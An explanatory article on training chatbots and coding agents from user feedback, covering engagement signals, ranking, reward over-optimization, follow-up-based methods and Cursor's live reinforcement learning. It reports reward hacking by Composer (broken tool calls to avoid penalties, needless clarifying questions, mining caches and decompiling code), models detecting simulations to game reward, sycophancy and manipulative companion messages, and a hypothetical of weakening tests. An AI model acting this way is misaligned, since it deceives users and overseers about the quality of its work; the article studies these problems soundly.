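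Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. Meta's general-purpose chatbot learned to say "bye" from the same pattern, and Nie and colleagues compare the pattern to the sycophancy in OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so, as with hearts, a model can take a shortcut by recognizing the activity. Finally, the models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. If the user was already delighted, the next reply got a high score regardless of its quality.

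When a company compares several replies to the same prompt, most of the distortion from activity and earlier mood cancels out. But a model that has mainly learned to recognize activity and mood won't help much in choosing between replies. The preference for farewells and long answers remains, because it concerns the replies themselves.

### Ranking instead of reinforcement learning

As a compromise, Nie and colleagues used user-signal models only to help rank sampled replies. They kept two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up. For each prompt from user traffic, a language model writes several replies, and the preference models score them. The best reply goes into the next version's supervised fine-tuning data if its score is above a threshold. Later reinforcement learning relies on the annotators' preferences.

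The threshold partly undoes the cancellation, because prompts from activities with generally high scores will clear it more often. Nie and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing training prompts for reinforcement learning. Picking prompts with low average scores gave them four times too much romance and role-play, so they instead looked for prompts whose replies varied most in score.

The conversations used as prompts also influence the chatbot in ways the scores don't control. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the preference model's input. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier turns.

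Ranking applies less optimization pressure because it can only choose among replies that the language model already writes. With N samples, a reply's probability can rise at most N-fold. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence from the base model as

$$\text{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This divergence is 0.64 for four samples and only 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The tuned model can then write replies unlike those the preference model was trained on.

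Ranking can still lead to over-optimization. Gao and colleagues used a large preference model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimized against a smaller model, using either ranking or reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score rose and then fell. The two methods gave broadly similar results for the same gain in the smaller model's score, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Theoretical work discussed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also finds over-optimization in best-of-N sampling when N is large. Repeated rounds of training remove the N-fold cap, which is how Meta's general-purpose chatbot could pick up its habit of saying goodbye from groups of only four replies.

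The safe amount of optimization also depends on how much data the preference model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the real improvement that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimization has nothing more to gain and risks making the model worse. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The predicted dependence on data fitted their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, even after random noise had reversed a third of the labels, although a plain $\log M$ curve fitted almost as well.

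More data averages out random errors but not systematic biases, and a biased signal can do harm even when a company uses it only for ranking. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had an earlier Meta chatbot write 20 replies and picked the one most likely to get a response from the user, a signal close to "continues within ten minutes". The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, while annotators liked the results no better than before. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words halved the controversial share, and annotators preferred the results to the original chatbot's.

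### An earlier test at Chai

Chai Research, whose app offers AI friends and fictional characters, had already used ranking in a live product. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small preference models to predict whether users would keep chatting, ask for a different reply, or give a high star rating. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

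The method needed a lot of data, all of it from ordinary use. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% at 24 million examples. Chai ranked replies only at answer time, so the feedback never changed the chatbot's weights, which satisfies even the strictest reading of "not fine-tuning on user conversations". But Chai also published the conversations in anonymised form, so its users' privacy depended on how well the anonymisation worked.

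In a 30-day test, ranking replies by the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. Ranking them by the predicted chance that the user would accept a reply without asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two predictions raised length by 16.8% and retention by 30.3%. Irvine and colleagues say in their abstract that conversations up to 70% longer translate into over 30% more retention, but this test suggests that length is a poor predictor of whether people come back.

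### Is engagement good for users?

People who return to a character every day presumably benefit from it, and earlier research has found that AI companions can relieve loneliness. But a chatbot can also prolong a conversation in ways that users dislike. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps, including Chai, with 1,200 simulated chats that ended in a goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that there was more to tell. In experiments with US adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger caused the increase, rather than enjoyment, and the messages also made people more inclined to leave the app for good. De Freitas and colleagues don't show that the apps learned this from engagement data.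 Still, a model that predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes would count an angry response as a success.

Short tests can also overstate how much people like a warm chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to chat every weekday for four weeks with versions of Llama that were more or less relationship-seeking. People rated the more relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with these versions, while the chats had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower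 well-being, through less contact with other people.

Meta's seven-day tests cover the period in which warmth is most appealing. Longer tests might not help, because people could keep coming back out of attachment after they had stopped enjoying the chats. Nie and colleagues also tracked refusals, tone and safety, but these all describe the chatbot's replies. None of their measures shows whether a 19% rise in depth came from better company or a stronger habit.

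## Reading feedback from what users write next

People who dislike a chatbot's reply rarely click a thumbs-down, but many write back to explain what was wrong. A language model can turn these follow-up messages into labels, which gives a company far more feedback than its buttons do. The company can use the labels to train a preference model or to fine-tune the chatbot directly. Researchers have tested both options mostly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats.

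### From a complaint to a label

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks whether water is wet and asks for a YES or NO answer. The chatbot replies that yes, water is wet. The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

To extract the feedback, a company gives a second language model the request, the reply and the follow-up, along with a list of categories and an example of each. This follow-up belongs under corrections, because the user points out an instruction the chatbot missed. If the user had asked an unrelated question, the right label would be "no feedback".

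A model can identify feedback more accurately when it is given a list of categories to look for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, had the open model Mixtral look for rephrased requests, corrections, complaints without a correction, requests for clarification, and praise. Mixtral marked 134 passages in their test conversations, and 58 matched the 101 that a human annotator had marked. When they dropped the categories and asked only for signs of satisfaction, it marked 693 passages, and none matched the annotator's.

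The 2024 study reported feedback in 77 of 223 English conversations, taken from a collection of chats with 25 different models. Only 9 of the 101 cases of feedback were praise. A comparable dataset from a 2019 chatbot had 11 cases in 100 conversations, less than half the newer rate.

Later counts vary widely because researchers define feedback differently. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found criticism in 17% of WildChat follow-ups and praise in 1%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counted refinements of the original request, which brought the share to about 36% of follow-ups. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in the second message of 30 out of 34 hand-labelled WildChat conversations. The broad definitions include requests such as adding a label to a chart's axis, which may mean only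 that the user thought of something new.

A company could avoid this difficulty by measuring behavior instead, such as how long people keep chatting. But Pang and colleagues found that choosing replies to keep people talking can make a chatbot more controversial and less friendly. A user's follow-up message at least shows whether they were pleased or angry.

### WildReward: a preference model trained on follow-ups

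Peng and colleagues used users' follow-up messages to train a preference model called WildReward. They kept English and Chinese conversations that needed no images, web searches or outside documents. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then sorted each follow-up into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. Its instructions were to choose neutral unless the evidence for another level was strong.

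Peng and colleagues then corrected the labels in two ways. Because praise was scarce, they relabeled neutral follow-ups as positive if they were close to a positive one in both topic and position, which added about 12,300 positive examples. They also used gpt-oss-120b to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected 572 labels as a result. Discarding the remaining neutral cases left 186,000 examples for training. Each contains a conversation history, a request, a reply and a grade from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

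These examples contain no pairs of replies, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't apply. Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression, which turns each grade $g$ into three yes-or-no predictions: whether it is above 1, above 2 and above 3. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the grade is above $k$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(g>k)\log p_k + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(g>k)\big)\log(1-p_k)\Big]$$

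where $\mathbb{1}(g>k)$ is 1 if the grade is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The final score is the expected grade, $r = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3$.

Suppose WildReward's three probabilities for the reply about water are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05. The score is then 1.95, and the loss is 0.63 because the true grade for a correction is 2. If the user had thanked the chatbot instead, the grade would be 4 and the loss 4.96. A prediction that is wrong by two grades therefore changes the weights much more than one that is nearly right.

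Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional preference models, which developers typically train on large sets of paired comparisons. The largest of these has 70 billion parameters, and the larger version of WildReward has 8 billion. The table gives the percentage score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | WildReward (8B) | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
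| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward trails the best conventional model on five of the seven tests, but leads on the two that most directly test whether a preference model can pick a correct reply without being misled by length or style. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. If they are right, what users write next would have an important advantage over hearts, since Meta's P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

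However, some of this skill may have come from gpt-oss-120b. When a follow-up was unclear, the model's instructions allowed it to rate the reply itself, labeling good replies as positive and misleading ones as rejections. An unknown share of the 186,000 labels may therefore reflect the ratings of a much larger language model. Training a second WildReward without those labels would show how much the users' feedback contributed.

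The benchmarks do help settle a question that hearts left open, which is whether a model can learn to rank replies from single ratings. Most of the benchmarks require a choice between replies to the same prompt, and WildReward learned to make these choices from single replies, each with its own grade.

The 572 corrected refusals are only 0.3% of the data, but they had a large effect. On prompts that a chatbot should refuse, the smaller version of WildReward scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But the corrections also reduced how often it scored the helpful answer higher on harmless prompts, from 97% to 72%. If a few hundred labels can change a preference model this much, a company needs to know who supplied them.

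Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to tune Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each of 20,000 prompts, Llama wrote eight replies, WildReward scored them, and Llama trained on the best and worst with DPO. Llama wrote all the replies itself, so user feedback affected it only through the scores. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional preference model scored the replies. The average reached only 58.6 when Llama wrote all the replies before training began, so scoring the model's current replies seems to matter.

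The prompts came from a public instruction dataset, so no WildChat text entered the tuning stage. For WildChat's users, this satisfies even the strictest reading of "not fine-tuning on user conversations". It also suggests that a company can tune a model without using its users' prompts, although Meta's team found it important for practice prompts to resemble the preference model's training data.

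### Putting the same signal into the language model

The simplest direct method, fine-tuning on the recorded replies, can seriously damage a model. When Kleine Buening and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. In that benchmark, a language model compares the tested model's replies with a reference model's. Many of the recorded replies came from older and weaker models, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

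Training only on replies that users praised is safer, but the praise itself adds little. In the 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on about 8,400 praised replies beat its original version in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while one fine-tuned on the same number of random replies won 75%. Most of the benefit apparently came from training on chatbot replies of any kind. Newer methods therefore use complaints to work out what the language model should have written.

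*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to find the complaints and summarize what each user wanted. For the question about water, the summary might be that the user wants a one-word answer. GPT-4 then writes a new reply, with instructions to follow the summary and be safe. The language model trains on the new reply as the preferred example and the recorded reply as the rejected one, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. In a second version, the model being trained writes both replies.

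This produced 20,281 pairs from about 149,000 conversations. Training on GPT-4's version raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9%. A similar number of pairs that GPT-4 judged without user feedback raised it to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the pairs without user feedback worked slightly better (40.6% against 39.4%), so user feedback added little on this benchmark.

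In *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model in training is given the complaint and writes its own improved reply instead of using one from GPT-4. It learns to prefer this reply to the recorded one, then writes new replies for the next round. The method suits the data because more conversations contained dissatisfaction (10,632) than satisfaction (4,478).

DRIFT begins with a warm-up on 491 cases in which a user disliked one recorded reply but liked its revision. The whole procedure raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 37.7% to 46.6%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. The warm-up alone reached 42.1% on the adjusted measure, so those 491 cases accounted for most of that gain.

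Jin and colleagues at Meta developed two methods called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They discarded ChatGPT's recorded replies and had Llama 3.1 write replacements. Where the user had asked for a change, they had Llama revise its reply to match and trained it on the two versions with DPO. They also had Llama summarize each user's history into a profile of their preferences, such as concise answers with statistics, and included it in the prompt.

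Their other method works even when the user never wrote back. Llama generates 64 replies to a request, and an existing preference model scores them using the user's profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a training pair. This is partly a preference-model method, but the profile is the only information the preference model gets from these users.

Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge replies as each user would. Llama's win rate against the original ChatGPT replies rose from 32.5% to 54.9% after tuning with revisions, and to 52.5% after tuning with profile-based scores. Ten human participants also preferred the two tuned models to the original Llama, in 73% and 74% of comparisons respectively.

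Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method needs no new reply at all. The language model first computes the probability of each token in the recorded reply as usual. It then does so again with the user's next message added to the prompt. If the $i$-th token has probability $q_i$ the first time and $q_i'$ the second, training raises or lowers its probability according to

$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i'}{q_i}$$

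In the example about water, suppose the model gives the comma after YES a 60% chance, but only 6% given the complaint. Then $A_i$ is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. The word YES was fine, so its probability should change much less. If the next message is unrelated to the reply, $A_i$ stays near zero and the model learns almost nothing.

On 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback dataset, this method raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 46.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded replies from the same dataset had halved the model's score. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9%, or to 50.7% when the conversations were a random sample from WildChat. The method can also adapt quickly to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the tuned model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original. Kleine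 Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish honest users from hostile ones, who could presumably change the model's behavior just as fast.

| Method | User data | Use of recorded replies | Use of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward | 186,000 graded replies | Training data for the preference model only | Source of the grades |
| WildFeedback | 20,281 pairs | Rejected examples, in the GPT-4 version | Guide to writing the preferred reply |
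| DRIFT | 10,632 conversations with complaints, plus 491 before-and-after cases | Rejected examples; also preferred ones in the 491 cases | Guide to writing the preferred reply |
| RLHI, revisions | Conversations from 1,268 users | None | Guide to writing the preferred reply, and material for the profile |
| RLHI, profile-based scores | User requests and histories | None | Material for the profile |
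| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 14,000 conversations | Tokens made more or less likely | Context for recomputing the probabilities |

None of these methods trains the language model to write the user's own messages, but private details from a follow-up can still end up in a training target, because a good revision will include them. Suppose the person with the broken boiler writes back to correct the street address. In WildFeedback, DRIFT and RLHI's revisions, training would make a letter with the corrected address more probable. In WildReward, the correction would only lower the old letter's grade, although the preference model might still see the new address in the history of a later example.

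### Is the signal too noisy?

Liu and colleagues doubted that follow-ups make good training data. They found that the prompts that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. Many users in one dataset were trying to get a chatbot to break its rules, and they praised it when it did. Training a model to imitate praised replies could therefore make it less safe.

They then tested whether complaints help by having GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each of 1,000 replies that users had complained about. One was based on the original request alone, and the other also took the complaint into account. When given only the original request, a conventional preference model preferred the version informed by the complaint just 19% of the time. This is unsurprising, since a reply that meets a request the user made later can look odd next to the first message. But even when the model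 was also given the complaint, it preferred the informed version only 48% of the time.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 replacements per run. The table shows the models' scores when the complaints came from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

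| | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Replacements written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Replacements written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the harder ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that the models learned to guess at unstated preferences, which makes answers worse when the request is already precise.

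Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints do improve replies but that the language models used as judges fail to detect the improvement. To test this on known errors, they took 500 difficult prompts, mostly in mathematics and programming, with good replies from OpenAI's o3. They then had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety-critical detail, to make 2,000 faulty replies, and write a user complaint about each error.

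Two models then revised the faulty replies, with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

| | Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | Qwen3-8B, planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | Qwen3-8B, real complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
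| Fixed without the complaint | 86.3% | 42.7% | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed with the complaint | 95.6% | 77.9% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the fixed reply when only the informed revision worked | 54.6% | 80.9% | 34% | 54% |

The last row is their main evidence. In these cases only one of the two revisions had solved the problem, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro often called a tie or chose the other one when it compared them directly. It did worst on errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix unaided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that models struggle to judge what they can't correct, and that improvements in style skew their judgments. A complaint would then be most valuable in the cases where an automated judge is least able to detect its value.

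The evidence is strong for planted errors but weaker for real complaints. The automated check judged whether each revision fixed what the complaint described, and only one of the two revisions had been written with knowledge of the complaint. That is fair when the complaint describes a known error, but a real complaint can be mistaken. The check also agreed well with human annotation on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

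Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed a lot of the noise first. They left out praise, and their filter rejected 52% of the remaining feedback because it reflected personal taste, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later wants it to be vegan. So even by their account, about half of all complaints shouldn't change a model for everyone. They also revised only individual replies and didn't train a model on the results, so they haven't shown that Liu and colleagues' poor scores on WildBench came from a biased judge.

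Jin and colleagues trained one model on replies revised using users' complaints and another on replies rewritten from scratch. When o3 judged the results with access to each user's history, the first model won 54.9% of comparisons with ChatGPT and the second won 47.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, which isn't tailored to particular users, they scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%. Training on complaints seems to help a model learn the preferences of the users who complain, which general benchmarks barely measure.

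But that gain depended on filtering. Without it, training on revisions improved the user-based score by only 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Part of the filter was a conventional preference model, which threw out any revision it scored below the original. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about automated judges, this kind of filter also throws out some genuine corrections.

WildReward avoids this problem during training, because reading a complaint is much easier than finding the error behind it. It faces the problem again when it scores new replies, because no user has commented on them and it has to find the mistakes unaided. It scored 65.6% on the correctness benchmark, the best result in the comparison, but the tuned model can still learn many errors that it misses.

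## Cursor: training directly on how programmers react

A preference model has to score replies that no user has seen. A company with enough traffic can avoid this by showing the model's new output to real users and training on their reactions within hours. The code editor Cursor has done this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the editor has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor's posts on live training, from September 2025 and March 2026, predate both changes.

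Cursor's method is direct because training makes the recorded outputs themselves more or less probable. Neither post describes a learned preference model. Cursor considered one for Tab and decided against it, but the post about Composer doesn't fully rule one out.

### Tab: when to suggest an edit

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays a suggestion, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it's best to show none when the code so far doesn't contain enough information for any model to guess the next edit.

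One solution is a separate model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, seems to have had one in 2022. It was a logistic regression with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. This filter is in effect a very small preference model, and it doesn't change the language model's weights. Jackson and colleagues call the approach viable, but they wanted to use what Tab had already learned about code and to stop it from producing bad suggestions in the first place.

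They therefore trained Tab on rewards. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The expected reward is positive only if the chance is above 25%. To set a different threshold $\tau$, Cursor would use a reward of $1-\tau$ for an accepted suggestion and $-\tau$ for a rejected one. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

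Training follows the policy gradient, a standard result in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model did (a suggestion or nothing), and $R$ is the reward. Each update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. This method doesn't require a separate estimate of $p$, though Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab learns some internal estimate of it during training.

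An outside team has built an open-source version of the method for Continue, another coding assistant. In RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while making another edit or waiting ten seconds counts as rejection. This rule doesn't require a separate reward model, but it can record a rejection when the programmer was only interrupted.

Cursor released the new Tab model on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*. It makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefit by having fewer bad suggestions to ignore. If they had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, the number they rejected would have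 fallen by about 30%.

### Why the data has to be fresh

The policy gradient formula averages over what the current model does, but after an update, the existing records describe what the previous model did. Suppose the old model made a bad suggestion half the time and the new one makes it 5% of the time. Half the old records would then be about a suggestion the new model rarely makes, and few would show what it does instead. Trainers can reweight old records by the ratio of new to old probability. But if a suggestion's probability has risen from 1% to 50%, each record of it would count 50 times, so a handful of odd reactions could dominate the update.

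Cursor's answer is to release new versions quickly. Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours on average, although many of them don't lead to a suggestion.

Even fresh data doesn't show whether a user would have accepted a suggestion that Tab withheld. If the model stopped making suggestions altogether in some situation, there would be no user reactions to correct it. This is partly why policy gradient methods rely on some randomness in the model's choices.

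### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built Composer 2 by training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further on code, then using reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. The model is rewarded for the quality of its solution, coding style and communication, and penalized for faults such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

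A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, therefore added training on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
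3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights according to the rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through regression tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions.
5. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and progress requires large batches. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

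They don't explain how a response becomes a reward. In a post about its agent software, Cursor describes two measures of quality. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model judges from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. If Cursor also uses these measures as rewards, a learned model plays a part in training. But that model interprets a reaction that has already happened, as the labelling model behind WildReward does, whereas a preference model predicts reactions to replies nobody has seen.

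In a live A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals. If the changes are relative, a 20% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have dropped to about 19.4%. The three measures could also improve if the agent attempted less, because users are more likely to keep safe edits and small jobs finish sooner.

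Live training seems to refine Composer's behavior more than it accounts for the model's ability. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, and the technical report attributes its progress to the extra training on code and the simulated sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, also focuses on simulation, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and doesn't mention live reactions. One of its new methods inserts a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong, then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gives with the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is similar, but uses the user's complaint as the hint. By then Cursor was also working with SpaceX's AI unit. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5 was the first model the two trained together.

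### Broken tool calls and needless questions

During live training, Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then get −1, making an honest attempt the better choice.

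The second shortcut was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking the worse option, even if Composer rarely edited anything. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

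Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion. That works for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for anything, but a Composer user is waiting for a result. Thumbs-up data had the opposite effect at Meta, where it led the preference models for social chatbots to score clarifying questions too low.

### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because there may be a flaw anywhere from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, it just produces a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a "bug report".

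Cursor's own examples give this claim only limited support. Cursor found the fall in editing through monitoring, and users' annoyance evidently hadn't lowered the reward enough to stop it. Cursor was also discarding the examples with broken tool calls, in which users might have shown their annoyance. Monitoring also works in simulations. During the training of Composer 2.5, Cursor's monitoring tools detected, without any help from users, that the model had recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover Python cache and had decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface.

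Live training removes one kind of cheating because there is no simulation for the model to detect. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks to earn more reward there. Programmers can also notice failure more easily than most chatbot users, because they can run the code. If they paste an error message into the chat, the agent's work probably failed.

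The argument is weakest for faults that users can't see. Suppose Composer makes a failing test pass by weakening it, or adds a login page with a security hole. The programmer may be pleased and keep the code. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, but the hole might go unnoticed for months.

Cursor treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, but a programmer who gave up on the agent and finished the job by hand may also move on. The Keep Rate would show this if the programmer had replaced the agent's code, but not if the agent had only asked questions and written no code.

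Users also won't complain about a habit they like. Meta's general-purpose chatbot learned to say "bye" because users really did give hearts to farewells, and live training on hearts could have taught it the same habit. A preference model can fail by mispredicting reactions, or by correctly predicting reactions that are a poor guide to quality. Live training avoids only the first problem. It might have prevented the failure of version 12 of Meta's social chatbots, in which the preference model overrated unfamiliar replies.

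### Fresh reactions or a reusable scorer

| | Cursor's live training | Meta's P[Love] |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Over 400 million Tab requests a day; billions of tokens per Composer cycle | 100,000 hearts, from roughly 100 million replies |
| Speed | 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, about 5 for Composer | One to two days of tuning, after collecting hearts and training P[Love] |
| Old feedback | Loses value with each update | Reusable until the preference model goes out of date |
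| Predicted reactions to a new version | None before release | Available before release |
| User text in tuning | Recorded outputs and the code around them | Prompts |

Live training suits products with heavy traffic and frequent reactions. A company with a thousandth of Tab's traffic would need nearly three months to gather the requests that Tab receives in two hours, and the data would be out of date if the model had changed in the meantime. By contrast, P[Love] could keep scoring new replies even if users gave no more hearts.

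Cursor may have fewer user reactions to learn from in the future. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Each reaction would be more informative, because the user would be judging a finished result, but Cursor would collect fewer of them in a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues also want to tailor Composer to particular organizations, which would divide the data further.

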